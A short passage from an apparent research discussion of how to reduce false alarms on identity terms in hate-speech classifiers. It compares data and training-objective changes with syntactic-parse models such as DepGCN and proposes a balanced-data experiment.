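The comparison is less direct for identity terms. Adding harmless text, choosing harder tweets and penalising the weight of group names each reduced false alarms on text that mentions a group. The best corresponding result for parses is the drop in false alarms that Burnap and Williams found in tweets about Jason Collins, but their classifier also caught less hate there, and DepGCN raised more false alarms than the BiLSTM. These results are a reason to try changing the data and the training objective first. They don't show that a parse would add nothing afterwards, because the syntactic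 models were trained on skewed tweets in which the word alone was already a good guide to the label. Training DepGCN on balanced posts, once with real parses and once with trivial trees, would show whether structure helps when the word alone is no longer a good guide.
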